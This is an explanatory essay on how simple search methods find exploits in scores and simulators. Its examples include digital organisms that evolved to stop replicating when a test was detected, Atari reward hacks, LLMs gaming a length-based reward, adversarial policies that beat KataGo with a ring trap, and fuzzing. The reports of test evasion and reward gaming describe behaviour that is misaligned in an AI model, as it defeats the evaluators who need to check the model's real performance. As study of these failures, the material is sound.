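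Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Like those of Lenski and colleagues, his programs copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. He first tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

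Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones like those in the normal environment. Programs then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. For the final fix, Ofria compared each program's actual copying speed with its ancestors' as it ran, and deleted any program that copied faster. Nothing in these programs represented the experimenter or the purpose of the test. Each fix changed which variants survived, and mutation kept producing new ones.

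Watching the behaviour was often the quickest way to discover an exploit. Krčah saw on video that a tenfold improvement in jumping scores came from a pole falling over. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. That works for a handful of winners, which is all Sims inspected, but nobody could watch all 30,000 candidates from a single run.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

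Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error, making actions that led to reward more likely. It can therefore learn from individual actions as well as from a final score. Dharna and colleagues argue that, even with this extra information, it routinely finds exploits similar to those that evolutionary algorithms find, which suggests that the exploits don't depend on some peculiarity of evolution.

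Sims's falling towers closely resemble bodies that reinforcement learning later produced in a two-dimensional simulator. Another close match involves walking without feet. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but MAP-Elites found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Years later, Batra and colleagues ran a similar search with a simulated humanoid, after removing a rule that ended the trial when its torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

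The second match is weaker than it looks because Batra and colleagues' algorithm combines reinforcement learning with the MAP-Elites idea of collecting many different behaviours, so the two searches had a lot in common. Lehman and colleagues also classify elbow-walking as a legitimate solution, since the task was to move without using the feet and the robot did. Two examples can show that both methods can find such solutions, but not that they find them equally often or with similar effort. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent guided by a language model that found an exploit in the game NetHack that earlier algorithms had missed.

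The number of tries is known for one of the newer cases. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes two teams of agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to move objects to protect themselves. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders later responded by locking the ramps in place. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues explain that surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

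That is more than 12,000 times as many tries as Sims's largest typical run, even though reinforcement learning gets more information from each try. The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better at finding exploits, because the exploits were so different. A tall creature only has to fall over, while box surfing takes several coordinated actions, and the seekers had little reason to try it until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. Other exploits in the same environment needed less preparation. In an early version without outer walls, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

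A very simple optimiser can also exploit a simulator that is itself a neural network. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues include, Ha and Schmidhuber trained networks to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a tiny controller to survive monsters' fireballs inside the imitation. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, none of which work in the real game. The imitation was accurate only in situations like those in its training data, and the controller scored well by steering it into other situations. The controller also received the network's internal state as input, which is like letting a player see the game's memory.

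### The runs that nobody counted

In each of these stories, a simple search found an exploit, so an optimiser doesn't always need to understand the task to find one. The stories don't show how often such searches succeed, because the collections leave out the runs in which nothing unusual happened.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Many of the anecdotes aren't exploits, since the collection also covers legitimate inventions and similarities to biology. Even if all 90 submissions had been exploits from runs the size of Sims's, they wouldn't show how often such runs find one. The rate would be one run in ten if the researchers had carried out 900 runs between them, but one in a thousand if they had carried out 90,000. A collection of successes therefore can't establish Sims's claim that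 evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy.

The missing runs also weaken the estimate of Feldt's hit rate. With a hit rate of one in 20,000, a project has only about a 5% chance of finding the exploit in its first 1,000 candidates. If 100 projects had simulators with such flaws, around five would find one that early, and those five would be the most likely to send in a story. The overflow is still persuasive evidence of a high hit rate because its mechanism explains why hits should be common. An early success without such an explanation would be much weaker evidence.

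There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so a researcher who finds an exploit, fixes the simulator and starts again may never mention it. Exploits could therefore be much more common than published papers suggest. Lehman and colleagues believe that badly chosen scores are probably the most common source of surprise in their field. They propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, which would help, but it would still rely on memory and would not count evaluations.

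The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has the same limitation, because they also chose its 26 anecdotes for being surprising. The anecdotes cover the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 are new first-hand accounts. Lehman and Clune co-wrote both collections, so the sequel is not an independent check on the original.

The anecdotes also rarely show how a more sophisticated optimiser would have done on the same flawed evaluator. Lehman and colleagues include one comparison, from lens design. A non-evolutionary algorithm had identified two families of designs thought likely to be the best possible. An evolutionary search then found a design that met every formal requirement and scored twice as well, but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues do not report how many designs either algorithm tried, so the evolutionary search may have scored better only because it tried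 more designs.

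## A basic evolution strategy that found a bug in Q*bert

An experiment with Atari video games compared a simple optimiser with a more sophisticated one, which most of the simulator anecdotes do not do. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight games using two evolution strategies, a very simple one from the 1970s and a more elaborate one that OpenAI had published the year before. Both had the same computing budget, and the game's score was the proxy for playing well. In Q*bert, the simple strategy found a bug worth almost a million points.

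### Averaging the best of 798 random changes

Each network receives the last four frames of the game as small grey images and chooses a joystick action. About 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its choice. The simple method, known as a canonical evolution strategy, changes them like this:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Make 798 variants of the network by adding a little random noise to every weight.
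3. Play one game with each variant and record the score.
4. Rank the variants by score and keep the best 50.
5. Average the noise from those 50, counting the best scorers most heavily, and add the result to the current weights.
6. Go back to step 2.

Keeping 50 of 798 gives 4 bits of selection per round. Averaging the 50 winners helps because the noise they have in common adds up, while the rest tends to cancel out.

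*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced OpenAI's version, which estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the score rises fastest. It tests variants in pairs, adding noise to the weights in one and subtracting the same noise in the other. If adding the noise scores better, the update moves the weights in that direction. Every variant, including the low-scoring ones, contributes to the update according to its rank. The method then passes its estimate to a standard neural network optimiser, which smooths the updates and adjusts their size.

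The gap in sophistication is modest, because both methods are feedback-guided searches. The elaborate one just processes the scores more cleverly.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each method three times per game, using 400 processors for ten hours per run. They report up to thousands of updates per run. A run with 1,000 updates would have included 798,000 games, at about 18 seconds of processor time per game. They then replayed each final network 30 times, each starting after a random delay of up to 30 steps.

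They then compared the methods' best runs with each other, then their second-best runs, and so on. The canonical strategy did significantly better in 9 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7. This is best read as a tie, because the tests account for variation between replays but not between training runs, and the team chose to average 50 variants after trying six different numbers on the same task.

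### Two exploits in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoiding enemies, and completes a level by changing every platform to the right colour. In one of the three canonical runs, the final network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly, reaching close to a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game responded this way.

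The three canonical runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over their replays, compared with 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 for OpenAI's method. In the first run, the network scored low in 22 of its 30 replays, so the other eight must have averaged nearly a million points. Its weights were the same in every replay, and only the start of the game differed.

An exploit that works in 8 of 30 attempts is unreliable, but a player can retry it. At that rate, 15 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one huge score.

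Three runs of each method are too few to conclude that the simpler one is better at finding bugs. If OpenAI's method also had a one-in-three chance of finding the bug in each run, it would miss it in all three runs 30% of the time. The simpler method's one success in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The difference may be real, though. The canonical strategy gives the top variant about 8% of the total weight in each update, while OpenAI's gives it about 0.25%, so a rare lucky variant influences the canonical search much more. But both methods weight variants by rank, so a million-point game counts no more than any other first place. One lucky game probably wouldn't have been enough, and variants close to the current network must have kept triggering the bug.

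The other Q*bert exploit did not rely on a bug. The network collected some points, stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the edge and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain a new one, so it could repeat the cycle. The circling boat in Coast Runners exploited that game's scoring in much the same way. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made the Q*bert cycle possible by letting games continue after a death, so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives.

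The evolution strategy also used raw game scores. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip rewards so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Without clipping, networks concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Alien, for example, the network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear to collect points for killing them. It failed to detect when the invincibility ran out.

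### Stuck at the bottom of the sea

Both methods did badly at some things that a human player would find obvious. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Most runs produced a network that steered the submarine to the seabed, fired left and right, and soon died from lack of oxygen. In Enduro, a racing game, most networks kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, and the car bounced backwards whenever it hit another. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both as local optima, solutions that small changes rarely improve even though much better ones exist.

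Surfacing for air probably lowers the score at first, because the submarine gives up some shooting before the extra time adds points. Q*bert already rewards hopping around, so a search that was improving at ordinary play could find the bug by chance. A person would find surfacing easier to discover than the bug.

### Atari without any learning

Some games require even less than the canonical evolution strategy. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested blind search on 13 Atari games. The search generated networks with more than four million random weights each, played the game with every network and kept the best. It used roughly a billion frames per game, and each playthrough was capped at 20,000 frames, so it played each game at least 50,000 times.

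They compared it with OpenAI's evolution strategy, with a simple genetic algorithm that mutates the best networks, and with two reinforcement learning methods. One of these, DeepMind's DQN, learns to predict how many points each action will eventually bring. The other, A3C, adjusts the probability of each action. Random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. Some of its best and worst results were:

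| Game (higher is better) | Random search | Genetic algorithm | OpenAI's evolution strategy | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 370 | 797 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −6,502 | −15,443 | −13,062 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 760 | 163 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 1,390 | 5,861 |
| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 95 | 729 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 76,273 | 1,267,410 | 279,987 |

In Frostbite, a search of less than an hour found a random network that scored 3,620 through legitimate play rather than an exploit. The network crossed moving rows of ice to build an igloo, went inside for a large bonus, and then repeated this on a harder level. Its median score over 200 new starts was 3,170, so it hadn't just memorised one lucky sequence of moves.

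DQN trained on only a fifth as many frames, but did about five times as much neural-network computation and took 7–10 days. It learns more from each frame, but an emulator can produce more frames with little computation. Such and colleagues compared against the original 2015 DQN rather than its improved successors, and they suggest that some of these games were easier than people had thought.

### "Random search" that uses feedback

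*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) studied simulated robots learning to swim, hop, run or walk. Despite its name, the method is guided by results. Like OpenAI's, it tries random changes in mirrored pairs and moves towards the better of each pair. Its main simplification is that it trains a single table of numbers, which converts the robot's sensor readings directly into movements, instead of a neural network with several layers.

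With Mania and colleagues' method, a one-legged hopper reached the target score after 1,973 trials on average. TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed 10,000, and the best version of natural gradients, another standard method, needed 8,640. The two-legged walker took 24,000 trials, compared with 14,250 for TRPO, and the humanoid took 142,600, compared with roughly 130,000 for natural gradients. Mania and colleagues estimate that their method needed at most a fifteenth of the computation that OpenAI's method used to train the humanoid.

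The researchers tuned their settings on the same three random seeds used for these comparisons, which makes the method look better. They also ran a more demanding test with 100 new seeds, in which the method succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except the walker, where it succeeded only 20% of the time.

The search also found that the humanoid could exploit its reward by standing still. It received 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so it could earn almost 5,000 over the full 1,000 steps, while earlier researchers had counted 2,500 as success. Mania and colleagues had to remove this bonus during training to get the robots to move.

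They think its designers probably added the bonus to help methods that choose actions at random. Random actions keep a robot moving slightly, so it can't easily settle into standing still. Their own method always picks the same action in the same situation, which makes standing still easy. A flaw in a score can therefore trap one optimiser but not another, regardless of which is more sophisticated.

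### The price of not having a gradient

Theory suggests that none of these methods should work well on large networks. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) considers an optimiser that can only measure scores, two at a time. It needs on the order of d/ε² steps to get within ε of the best score, where d is the number of adjustable parameters, while a method that receives the gradient needs on the order of 1/ε². The paper proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method restricted to scores can avoid the extra factor of d in general.

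A pair of scores gives the slope in only one direction, while a gradient gives it in all d dimensions. Let g be the gradient and u a random direction of length one. The optimiser measures the slope along u, which is g·u, and moves that far along u. Its progress is (g·u)², which averages |g|²/d because u is equally likely to point any way. Moving along the gradient itself would achieve |g|², which is d times as much, or 1.7 million times as much for the Q*bert network.

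In practice the gap was far smaller. Salimans and colleagues needed at most about eight times as many time steps as TRPO to match its final performance on simulated robots, using networks with more than 4,000 weights.

One reason is that TRPO has no exact gradient either. It can't differentiate through the simulator, so it has to estimate the effect of its actions by trying them. That becomes harder as trials get longer, because more actions might have caused the final score. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, prove that the number of trials needed to learn by varying actions depends on the length of the task and the number of action dimensions, while the number needed to learn by varying weights depends on how many weights there are. Evolution strategies therefore have an advantage on long tasks with small networks.

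A problem can also be much easier than its number of weights suggests. Salimans and colleagues give the example of duplicating every input to a linear model. This doubles the number of weights, but an evolution strategy with suitably adjusted step sizes behaves exactly as before. The difficulty depends on how many directions in weight space affect the score. Salimans and colleagues also got slightly better Atari results with larger networks than with smaller ones.

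### Billions of weights and 30 variants

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can train large language models using only 30 variants per round. For several years, researchers had mostly assumed that the method could not handle models that large. The team trained models with up to eight billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their method raised a seven-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 31.2% to 66.8%. With the same number of practice questions, the two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached at most 55.1%, even though the team had tuned their settings separately for each model.

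*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that for much of training, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Large random changes nearly always do some damage, but the amount of damage still shows which directions are better.

In their simplest model, each update moves a distance α in the useful direction and about α√(d/N) in useless ones, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants. With seven billion weights and 30 variants, that is about 15,000 units of noise for every unit of progress. The noise does little harm as long as the score is nearly flat in most directions. The harm depends on the score's total curvature, meaning how sharply it bends downwards across all directions, and not directly on the number of weights.

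Following only the best of the 30 variants also improved the model, but clearly less than combining all of them. Similarly, the majority vote on the Kaggle leaderboard did better than the best random list.

Dailey and colleagues used only thirty variants per round, but they scored each one on 800 problems and ran 500 rounds, which comes to 12 million answers. Later work has reduced the computation needed for each round. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses a compressed form of noise that takes much less memory and computation. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi halve the number of evaluations per random direction and test on models of up to 14 billion weights.

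Randomly changing a model's weights may have side effects. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that models trained with evolution strategies lost a significant part of their earlier abilities, and that their weights changed by orders of magnitude more than under GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how the methods exploit a bad reward. They rewarded models only for giving answers of about the right length, not for correct ones. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless training included a strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy favours solutions that still score well after small changes to the weights, and narrow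 exploits may not.

This experiment used one model and one reward, with four runs per setting. The Q*bert bug disproves any general claim that evolution strategies avoid exploits. It also shows that searching with noisy weights can still produce a network that fails when the game starts slightly differently.

### Guessing the weights of a language model

Gan and Isola (2026) also returned to blind search in *Neural Thickets*. They made up to 5,000 versions of a trained language model, each by adding random noise to the original. They scored each version on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new questions by vote. With equal training computation, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies.

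Much of the advantage came from the vote. A single best guess did substantially worse, and when the other methods also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown, compared with 70% for 2,000 random guesses on the same model. Some of the gain also came from formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final 86.7% came from answers that the original model had got right but laid out in a way the checker rejected, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Fixing the layout raises the score without making the model better at mathematics, and a blind search can't distinguish that from a real improvement.

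Two follow-ups add further doubts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 guesses per noise level on 18 models and retested the top 20 on new GSM8K problems. It found genuine improvements in 12 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original, so most had been lucky on the first test. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the model's score for each possible next word or word fragment. This also brought substantial gains after selection and voting, so the improvements don't necessarily come from better networks among the random weights.

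The guesses work only when they start from a model that is already good. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that help grows steadily with model size. Guessing did nothing for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and gave only small gains at 0.5 billion. Guessing from untrained weights scored close to zero at every size. The blind search took little compute because gradient-based training had already done most of the optimization.

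## Weak Go players that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers that nearly always beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, but lose to amateurs. If beating KataGo is a proxy for playing Go well, these attackers are exploits. A strong Go program ought to be harder to exploit than an Atari game, because it looks ahead and picks moves that are likely to beat its opponent, while an Atari game runs by the same rules however well the player is doing.

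In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that above 128 visits it plays better than any human.

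### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker trains like this:

1. Start with a small neural network with random weights.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose weights never change.
3. Train the network on its own moves only, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough (half its games at first, later three-quarters), switch to a stronger version of KataGo and go back to step 2.

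The attacker also uses a tree search, with 600 visits per move. Whenever this search reaches KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker can therefore run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it has no access to the network's weights and can't calculate gradients through them.

Step 4 provides partial credit. A random network would have almost no wins against full-strength KataGo to learn from. KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so the attacker could start against an early one that used no search and work up to the latest one with 131,072 visits. The attacker also learned from lost games, because its network had to predict details such as which player would end up owning each point.

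The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The trick stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while the result might still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

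They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

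Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip). Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the attacker used at most 14% as much computation. The attacker played 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Each of its games took about three minutes of GPU time, compared with 24 seconds for KataGo's, because many were against versions of KataGo that searched heavily.

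The attacker plays poorly against ordinary opponents. A team member who was new to Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. These results may slightly understate its strength, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played people.

### The ring of stones

The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones by placing a small group that looks doomed, which KataGo surrounds. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its last liberties and wins by capturing it. Wang and colleagues' Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might see how to save it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

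David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can come back around and the network can count the same liberties again, which makes the group appear much safer than it is. Large rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would have provided few examples to correct the error.

More search by KataGo only partly makes up for this. The team's expert examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the attacker while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The attacker had learned to set traps that took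 longer to close, so KataGo had to look further ahead to detect them.

People can use the trick too. The team's expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo set up by someone else. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. By contrast, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, *received* a two-stone advantage in a July 2026 match against KataGo and won two games to one. Shin had studied KataGo for months but won the deciding game by calmly building territory. The two players faced different versions of KataGo, but that can't explain a difference of eleven stones.

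### What more games could replace

The attack relied on a frozen opponent that it could play an unlimited number of times, access to that opponent's network, and an efficient learning algorithm. Playing more games could make up for the lack of some of these more easily than others.

To test how far an attacker can get without learning, Wang and colleagues wrote simple scripts that played random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, or a mirror image of the opponent's moves. When KataGo played without search, an older version lost every game to the random and edge scripts, and the latest version lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge script. An attacker that wins this often hardly needs search volume. But no script worked well once KataGo had four visits, and the passing patch stopped almost all of the scripts' wins even when KataGo didn't search.

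Random moves would almost never produce the ring attack. In one game that the team analysed, the attacker began its trap on move 20 and completed it on move 189, using about 85 of its own moves. Even if half of all legal moves would have worked at each of those turns, a random player would complete the trap only once in 2^85, or about 4 × 10^25, games. A million random games would provide only 20 of the 85 bits needed.

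A simple learning method might still work. An evolution strategy could use the same series of opponents, but it would usually learn only from the result of each game, while Wang and colleagues' method also learns from the individual moves. A method that needed seven times as many games, with the same average computation per game, would have used about as much computation as the lower estimate for KataGo's own training. With that much computation, the attacker could probably have trained a player as strong as KataGo and won half its games without an exploit.

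More games could more plausibly replace access to KataGo's network, because an attacker could use them to train a model to predict KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect Go to need more. A million games with about 100 KataGo moves each would provide 100 million examples, so the number of games needed is large but feasible.

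The attacker also won some games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting the moves of the program it had trained against. At a 6.1% win rate, 48 independent games would give a 95% chance of at least one win.

More games can't replace a frozen opponent, because they help only while the weakness remains. But an attacker can practise on a public program and then play a different, private one. People have used the ring attack to beat FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

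Finding a position that a program plays badly is easier than learning to reach one in a game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that collects many different situations in which a trained system does badly, much as MAP-Elites collected different gaits. It needs neither gradients nor a trained attacker. In Go, Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand. Black can always win from it with a simple strategy, but KataGo playing against itself lost as Black 40% of the time. A method like MADRID could use search volume to find such positions, but an attacker would still have to steer a real game into them.

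### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's training games (0.08% at first) to start from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

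In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. For each defence, they trained new attackers against the defended program. The compute shares below include any training an attacker inherited from earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 10% on the same basis, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

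| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
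| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a different kind of network | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't capture back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After Wu added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, the two attacks' win rates against the May 2024 network fell to 0% and 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of what KataGo had used. It learned to build a larger ring and won most of its games again.

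The second defence, which alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, made attacks harder but did not prevent them. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat each of the nine attackers it had trained against (the original and the first eight new ones). But the ninth new attacker, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions also found a ring attack, although it won only 4% of games at the same number of visits.

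The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The weakness remained, so local processing may not be the cause. The 467% is high mainly because the new program had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Adapting the original attacker took about 409 GPU-days. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, suggests that self-play or the strategy of Go may be responsible for the weakness.

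*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents ResTNet, which combines both kinds of network. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handles ring positions better than an ordinary network but is still vulnerable.

The attackers sometimes exploited flaws in their own training. While learning the gift attack, one attacker began dragging out games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was stalling in positions that counted as wins at the limit but would have become losses if play had continued. They started counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The attacker probably kept stalling because the penalty was only 1 point, while the penalty for a heavy defeat could reach 1.35. Raising the penalty for stalling to 1.6 eliminated the behavior.

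Finding new attacks takes much more computation than defending against known ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and they recommend developing ways to find attacks with less computation. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning, so that the attacker can't train against a fixed opponent.

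There is little evidence from more recent games. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that the Go champion Ke Jie claimed in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. Ke said that researchers had discovered the method by training very weak programs to play against strong ones. His account closely matches the ring attack and Pelrine's nine-stone win, so he may have been describing those older results. The report gives no game records or program versions, so it doesn't establish whether the method still works against the latest KataGo.

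## Fuzzing and the rising cost of each new software bug

A new attack on KataGo could take hundreds of GPU-days to train, so researchers have produced only a small number of them. Software testers can make thousands of tries a second on one processor, and they have counted the results. Their technique, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When Miller and colleagues tried it on 88 programs around 1990, more than 24% of them crashed, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Raise or Check?*

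A software bug is much like a loophole in a score, and the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator was both. Fuzzing experiments therefore show how many flaws a search can find in a given number of tries, and how quickly the number of tries needed for each new flaw rises.

### How a fuzzer works

The simplest kind, a blackbox fuzzer, does blind search and learns only whether the program crashed. AFL and LibFuzzer, two of the most popular fuzzers, are greybox fuzzers, which also record how far into the program's code each input gets. They work roughly like this:

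1. Start with some sample inputs, such as small image files for a program that displays images.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for example by flipping a few bits.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which branches it takes. (A branch is one of the paths the program can follow after a check such as "is this number negative?")
4. If the program crashes, save the input for a developer to examine.
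5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the samples.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 gives partial credit, which can save an enormous number of tries. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, mention a branch that runs only if a certain variable equals 780,234. If the variable is a 32-bit number copied from the input, a random value has a one-in-4.3-billion chance of being right. But if the program checks the number's four bytes one after another, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and needs about 256 tries to find the next byte. The whole number takes about 1,000 tries, or somewhat more in practice because many mutations change the wrong part of the input. If the program checks the whole number in one step, a partly correct number doesn't increase coverage (the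 share of the code that the inputs have reached).

The evaluator is a crash detector, which takes very little computation. The main experiment described below used programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second, whereas Sims needed over ten seconds of processor time to test one swimming creature.

A crash detector is also hard to fool. A crash is a real failure, and anyone can confirm it by running the same input again. Google's system automatically reruns the input on older versions of the program to find which change introduced the bug. The detector's main weakness is that it misses bugs that produce a wrong answer without a crash. A crash also doesn't show whether an attacker could use the bug. Thousands of crashes may come from the same bug, so testers have to group them before counting.

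### Trillions of inputs a day

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. If it ran at that rate throughout, it used about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug.

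By 2020, Google was fuzzing its own and open-source software on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. If all those machines had been running since December 2016, each bug would have taken about 3.5 machine-years on average.

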